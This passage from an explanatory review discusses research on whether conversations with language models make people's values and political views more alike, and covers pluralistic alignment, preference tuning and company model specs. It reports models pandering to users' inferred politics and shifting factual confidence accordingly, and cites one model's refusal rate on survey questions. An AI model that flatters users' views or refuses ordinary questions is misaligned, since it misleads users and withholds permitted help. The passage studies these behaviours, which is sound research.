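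By the third dilemma, none of the three LLM groups differed detectably from the control group in personal focus. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose personal focus kept rising, and the rest from the LLM groups, whose personal focus fell back. The whole session typically took under half an hour, so the effect was short-lived, though it could still matter to someone who makes a decision straight after a conversation. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks.

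The cause of the shift is unclear. The shift matches the individualistic lean that researchers have found in models' answers, and it occurred with all three models. But the conversations also took several minutes longer than reading the summary and required more active thought. A similar discussion with a friend might have had the same effect, which the study didn't test.

### What happened to the spread of values

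Rahman and colleagues measured spread as the distance between each person's profile of four scores and the average profile of everyone else in their group. Right after the conversations, when the directional shift was largest, they detected no loss of spread relative to the control group. On the third dilemma, the directional shift was gone, but spread was 8% to 22% lower than at the start in the LLM groups and 11.5% higher in the control group. The difference from the control group was statistically significant for ChatGPT and Gemini, but not for Claude.

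That may not be delayed homogenization, because a profile has both a direction and a magnitude. The direction is which values a person puts above others, and the magnitude is how strongly the person separates them. Suppose two people score zero on every value except self-enhancement and self-transcendence. One scores +1.5 and −1.5 on those two, and the other scores +0.5 and −0.5. Their profiles have the same direction, but the first has three times the magnitude. If the first person's scores shrank to +1 and −1, the two would become more alike without either changing their ranking.

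In the later contraction, people grew more alike in how sharply they distinguished between values, but there was no detectable convergence on a common ranking. Relative to the control group, the spread of magnitudes fell by 39% of its starting level, while the spread of directions fell by only about 5%, which is well within chance. Immediately after the conversations, directions had if anything become slightly more varied.

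Even the contraction in magnitude is hard to interpret. Roughly half of the overall difference in spread came from the control group becoming more varied, and that group had also read AI-written text. The result held under several measures of spread, but it appeared only after the conversation's influence on average priorities had gone, which is odd. It needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

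The finding of no convergence in direction is also weak, because detecting a change in spread takes many more people than detecting a change in an average. With 50 people per group, the study could reliably detect a change in overall spread only if it was at least about a quarter of the starting level. That is as large as the effect in the earlier four-person example, where everyone moved a quarter of the way toward the LLM's view. The angle between people's value profiles narrowed by 5 degrees, but the study could reliably detect only changes of about 23 degrees or more. If a single conversation drew everyone 5% closer to a common ranking, the study would almost certainly have missed it, though the effect could matter if it built up over hundreds of conversations.

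The participants' advice didn't detectably converge either, even though each model's replies were very similar across participants (average similarity about 0.89). The advice shared more words and ideas with the participant's own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Participants also had to write the advice themselves, with pasting disabled, whereas about half the text in Agarwal and colleagues' assisted condition came straight from the model. One weakness is that control participants with the same dilemma all read the same summary, which may have made their advice more alike too and hidden some convergence in the LLM groups.

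### Political views

A much larger experiment also found that people's views moved in a common direction without becoming less spread out. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals about subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers gave the models no side to argue and, in the policy conversations, told them only not to reveal their name or maker.

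On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' views of US political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points in one direction or the other, and their views on chatbot policy by 1.30. These figures overstate the models' influence because they also include random variation in how people answer the same question twice. Still, the policy conversations moved views significantly more than the travel conversations did, and about 44% of participants said their views had changed.

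To judge whether this influence was desirable, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, questions competing experts, discusses the issues in small groups and answers the same survey questions before and after. Proposals that gained support in earlier deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with LLMs. The travel group showed no sign of this pattern. The six models had similar effects, with no significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons.

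Deliberative polls and conversations with LLMs affected disagreement differently. In the polls, the standard deviation of views fell by 0.13 points and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31. After conversations with LLMs, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, though not significantly more than in the travel group, and the partisan gap hardly changed (+0.03). This may be because models adapt to the user's politics, but the study did not test that.

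A conversation with an LLM showed no sign of making Americans' political views more alike. Talking to other citizens did make them more alike, and many people regard that as a good way to form opinions. Whether it is harmful for views to become more alike therefore depends on how it happens and on which views people converge on.

### Convergence on facts and on values

Dan Williams, a philosopher, and John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, argue that chatbots draw people toward moderate views that match expert opinion, and that this may be a good thing. If many people hold false beliefs about vaccines or crime rates, a source that moves them toward the evidence will make their views more alike, and few would object to that loss of variety.

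Burn-Murdoch's test used simulated users, so it can show which way a chatbot pushes people with different politics, but it can't establish that real people would move. They may distrust the answer, argue with it or ask a question that invites a more agreeable one. *DeliberationBench* used real people, and its results support only part of the argument. Participants' views moved in the direction that informed discussion tends to move them, but people on opposite sides came no closer together.

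The argument is also much stronger for facts than for values. Criminologists have relevant expertise on whether the death penalty deters murder. But two people who agree that it does could still disagree about whether a state may execute someone, because that is a moral question and the research doesn't settle it.

When people's factual beliefs converge, they still risk making the same mistakes, but evidence can expose a factual mistake in a way that it can't expose a misplaced moral priority.

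Most of the studies of opinion can't separate a change in what people know from a change in what they value. Someone who becomes more favourable to a wealth tax after talking to an LLM may have learned how the tax works or may have come to care more about equality, and either could produce the same answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about values directly. A study of political opinion could avoid it by asking separately what people expect a policy to do and how much they care about each result.

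## Pluralistic alignment: building models for people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to represent or serve people whose values differ. If it works, millions of people could use one model without all hearing the same values from it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions of this goal, and a model that achieves one can still fail at the others.

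### Three kinds of pluralism

Suppose someone asks an LLM whether they should take in their ageing mother, who can no longer live alone.

A model with *Overton pluralism* would present the whole range of reasonable answers. (In political science, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) It might list the views that this is a child's duty, that the duty is only to make sure someone looks after her well, and that the child's own marriage and work deserve more weight, noting that many people hold the first. This suits advice because it lets the user weigh the answers, but it is less useful to someone who wants a one-line answer or a finished letter. Its usefulness also depends on where the range ends, since too wide a range gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones. Early systems combined a general model with several models trained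 on particular communities, and needed another model to summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do the whole job.

A model with *steerable pluralism* would answer from whatever perspective it is given. If a user mentions being a devout Catholic, its advice should follow from Catholic teaching. This approach fails when the model has learned only a stereotype of the perspective, or when the user never mentions one and gets the model's default answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a changed answer is weak evidence that the steering worked, because it may still misrepresent the perspective.

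A model with *distributional pluralism* would give each answer as often as some population does. If 60% of Italians would take the mother in, 60% of the model's answers would recommend it. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey, but each person who asks it for advice hears one answer, chosen by chance. Harmful views also appear in proportion to their popularity, and someone has to choose which population the model should match.

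Distributional pluralism would not prevent homogenization either. If everyone moves a quarter of the way toward the same answer, the standard deviation of their views falls by 25%. If each person instead moves a quarter of the way toward a view drawn at random from the original population, it still falls by about 21% (√(0.75² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.79), because mixing an extreme view with an unrelated one usually makes it less extreme. If these shifts were repeated many times, random draws from the original population would preserve about 38% of the initial standard deviation, while a single fixed answer would eventually remove all of it.

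Sorensen and colleagues also found that tuning tends to make models worse at matching a population. They compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. After tuning, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B. The distance rose in almost every comparison. Their explanation is that learning to predict text rewards a model for giving each answer as often as people do, and later tuning doesn't. These models are now old, and the study does not separate preference tuning from other kinds of further training.

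### Why tuning needs varied candidates

Zhang and colleagues illustrate a problem that affects every version of pluralism with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If all the candidate answers in preference tuning are secular, a religious rater still has to pick one, perhaps the warmest or the shortest. The data then reflects a preference for warmth or brevity but not the rater's preference for a religious reply. Recruiting more religious raters would not help, because they would be choosing among the same secular answers.

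This is common, since only 15% of independently sampled sets of four answers contained a traditional one. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%.

Their remedy, negatively correlated sampling, needs only a change to the request:

1. The researchers ask one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", with a marker at the start of each.
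2. The model writes a first answer, which might be secular.
3. When it writes the second, the first is already part of the text it is continuing. Since the request calls for diverse values, another secular answer becomes less likely. The same applies to the third and fourth.
4. The researchers split the text at the markers and offer the four answers as candidates.

Even then, 40% of the sets lacked a traditional answer and 47% lacked a survival-oriented one.

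To find out whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, an existing dataset of conversations about values. They used three sources of candidates: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the one Llama model. An AI judge chose whichever candidate best fitted a target value, such as traditional values. They then tried to move two Llama models toward that value in four ways:

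- **Prompt steering** puts ten example prompts and their chosen answers in the model's prompt, without any training.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.
- **Direct preference optimization** makes the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.
- **Group relative policy optimization** has the model generate new answers and rewards it when the judge prefers them to a candidate from the dataset.

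All four methods worked only with the negatively correlated candidates. With those candidates, the judge preferred the tuned model's answers to the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time for the three methods that involve training. With independently sampled candidates, it preferred them only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. The gains extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured.

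The same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results. That is fair for comparing sources of candidate answers, but it doesn't show that religious users would like the new replies. The experiment shows that models can learn neglected values from better candidates. But each tuned model leaned toward one value, so the experiment doesn't show that a single model can serve both grieving users well.

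Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three answers generated together and one default answer. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written reason. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree about the same prompt. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so it is easier to learn what a particular person prefers.

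### Personalization as a remedy

A developer who knows what each person prefers could give each of them a different model. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out mathematically what this might do to writing style. They represent a style as a set of frequencies, such as how often an author uses certain words or constructions. After each exchange with an LLM, author *i*'s style changes as follows:

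$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha_i)\,p_i^t + \alpha_i\left[(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i + \lambda_i\,q_i^t\right]$$

Here p is the author's current style, r is the author's preferred style, and q is the LLM's style. The author adapts at speed α, and λ is the pressure to conform to the LLM. The author ends up writing in the preferred style when λ = 0 and in the LLM's style when λ = 1.

The LLM can change too, by learning from what people write. If it is personalized, a share ρ of its new material comes from its own author and the rest from the whole population. When everyone faces the same pressure to conform, the eventual gap between two authors is a fixed fraction of the gap between their preferred styles:

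$$\text{shared model: } 1-\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{personalized models: } \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.8, a shared model leaves 20% of the original gap between authors' styles. A personalized model leaves 33% if half of its new material comes from the author who uses it, and 100% if all of it does. Retraining the shared model on people's writing changes the style they move toward, but not how far apart they end up. A shared model reduces the differences between authors, but eliminates them only if authors conform completely.

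Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors. After 200 rounds, diversity was 0.057 with no personalization and 0.171 with full personalization, on a measure where zero means everyone writes identically. They chose the settings for illustration and did not fit them to real writers.

In a further version, writers choose how far to conform to a shared model. Conforming makes their writing easier to read, but they lose some of their own voice. It also harms everyone else by making them less distinctive by comparison. Under this version's simplifying assumptions, anyone who conforms at all conforms more than is best for the group, provided the others value being distinctive. As in the 2021 theorem about hiring, choices that are sensible for each individual lead to a worse result overall.

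The equations describe style and are hard to extend to values because, in them, each author's preferred style r never changes. A personalized model therefore always has original differences between authors to preserve. The main fear about values is that using LLMs changes what people prefer. If a user's values had already drifted, a personalized model that learned from that user would learn the drifted values.

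### Models that adapt to a user's politics

Ordinary models already adapt to their users without anyone setting out to personalize them. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one test, they gave the models short biographies describing the user's politics, race, gender, age and education. All eight models in that analysis gave more liberal answers to liberals and more conservative answers to conservatives, with gaps of 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The other characteristics made little difference.

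Changing only a question's vocabulary, such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", moved models' answers by an average of 0.74 points toward the side that uses the new term. These swaps reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of paired questions for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed ones. The paired terms don't always mean exactly the same thing, so some of the movement may be a reasonable response to a different question.

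*AI Pandering* (2026) studied whole conversations, in which LLMs played users who hinted at their politics without stating them. ChatGPT and Grok moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also gave different users different news recommendations and different levels of confidence in the same facts.

Some of this could count as steerable pluralism. If two people disagree about what a country owes refugees, advice that starts from each person's own values may serve both better than advice that starts from the model's default. But in both studies, users could get a partisan answer without asking for one. The case for adapting is also much weaker for facts. A person's politics is no reason for a model to express more or less confidence in the safety of a vaccine, one of the subjects in *AI Pandering*.

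Neither study measured effects on real people. If models mostly repeat what users already think, people may rarely meet a good argument against their own position. The spread of views in the population could still stay the same or grow, so a study of homogenization would not detect this problem. Adapting to broad labels could also narrow views within groups. If every user who seems conservative gets the same conservative answer, conservatives could become more like one another while staying just as far from liberals. Sorensen and colleagues warn of a related problem, that broad categories can hide differences among the people they are supposed to represent.

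### Which views to leave out, and who decides

Few people want a model to present every opinion that anyone holds. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A popular belief that the evidence contradicts can therefore count as reasonable, though developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it, so a moral mistake that nearly everyone shared would count as correct.

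Developers could include only views with a minimum level of support, but that excludes small minorities and depends on whom the developer polls. A view held by 2% of Americans may be the majority view elsewhere. Showing how much support each view has would reduce false balance, though someone still has to decide which views to list. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* proposes that the people affected name the differences that matter, which leaves open who chooses those people.

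Developers also have to decide how to combine preferences that conflict. Suppose ten people rate two replies to the grieving user. Seven give the secular reply 9 out of 10 and three give it 2, while all ten give 6 to a reply that leaves room for faith. The secular reply has the higher average (6.9 against 6), but the other is better for the least satisfied people (6 against 2). Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that ranges from averaging the ratings to counting only the lowest, and choosing among them is a moral decision.

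In practice, AI companies make most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has Claude offer balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn this default off, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. Nobody can turn off the "hard constraints", which rule out things like helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints restrict actions, so they rarely determine which moral or political opinions Claude should present. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid helping to weaken people's "epistemic autonomy", roughly their ability to think for themselves.

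OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their products within them, and users direct the model within both. OpenAI justifies this arrangement by saying it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". The new version also explains how models should use conversations and stored memories to understand what a user wants. That could help people who never spell out their values, but it also gives models more signs of users' politics to adapt to.

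OpenAI and Anthropic have both sought outside opinions on how their models should behave, but they still make the final decisions. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review model behaviour in areas where values matter. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others as impractical. Anthropic asked for feedback on its constitution, and Navon (2026) responded in *Claude's Constitution* with a critique from Jewish ethics. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, law professor Yuval Shany and his co-authors welcome Anthropic's decision to publish its guidelines but object that it is unclear what sources they draw on.

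These documents state aims, and both companies admit their models fall short of them. Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Reuters report summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

Tests of political even-handedness have given mixed results. In Anthropic's own test, reported by Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A model could score well and still pander, by agreeing with liberals and conservatives equally readily. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' newer test, Claude Haiku 5.5 had the smallest gap between its answers to liberals and conservatives, at 0.61 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 0.68. On multiple-choice questions, a change of vocabulary reversed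 GPT-6 Luna's position 20.9% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5's less than 1%. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the biography questions at the first attempt. The biography test required a choice from five options, so it could not show whether either model would explain the other side's case to a user who asked in an ordinary conversation.
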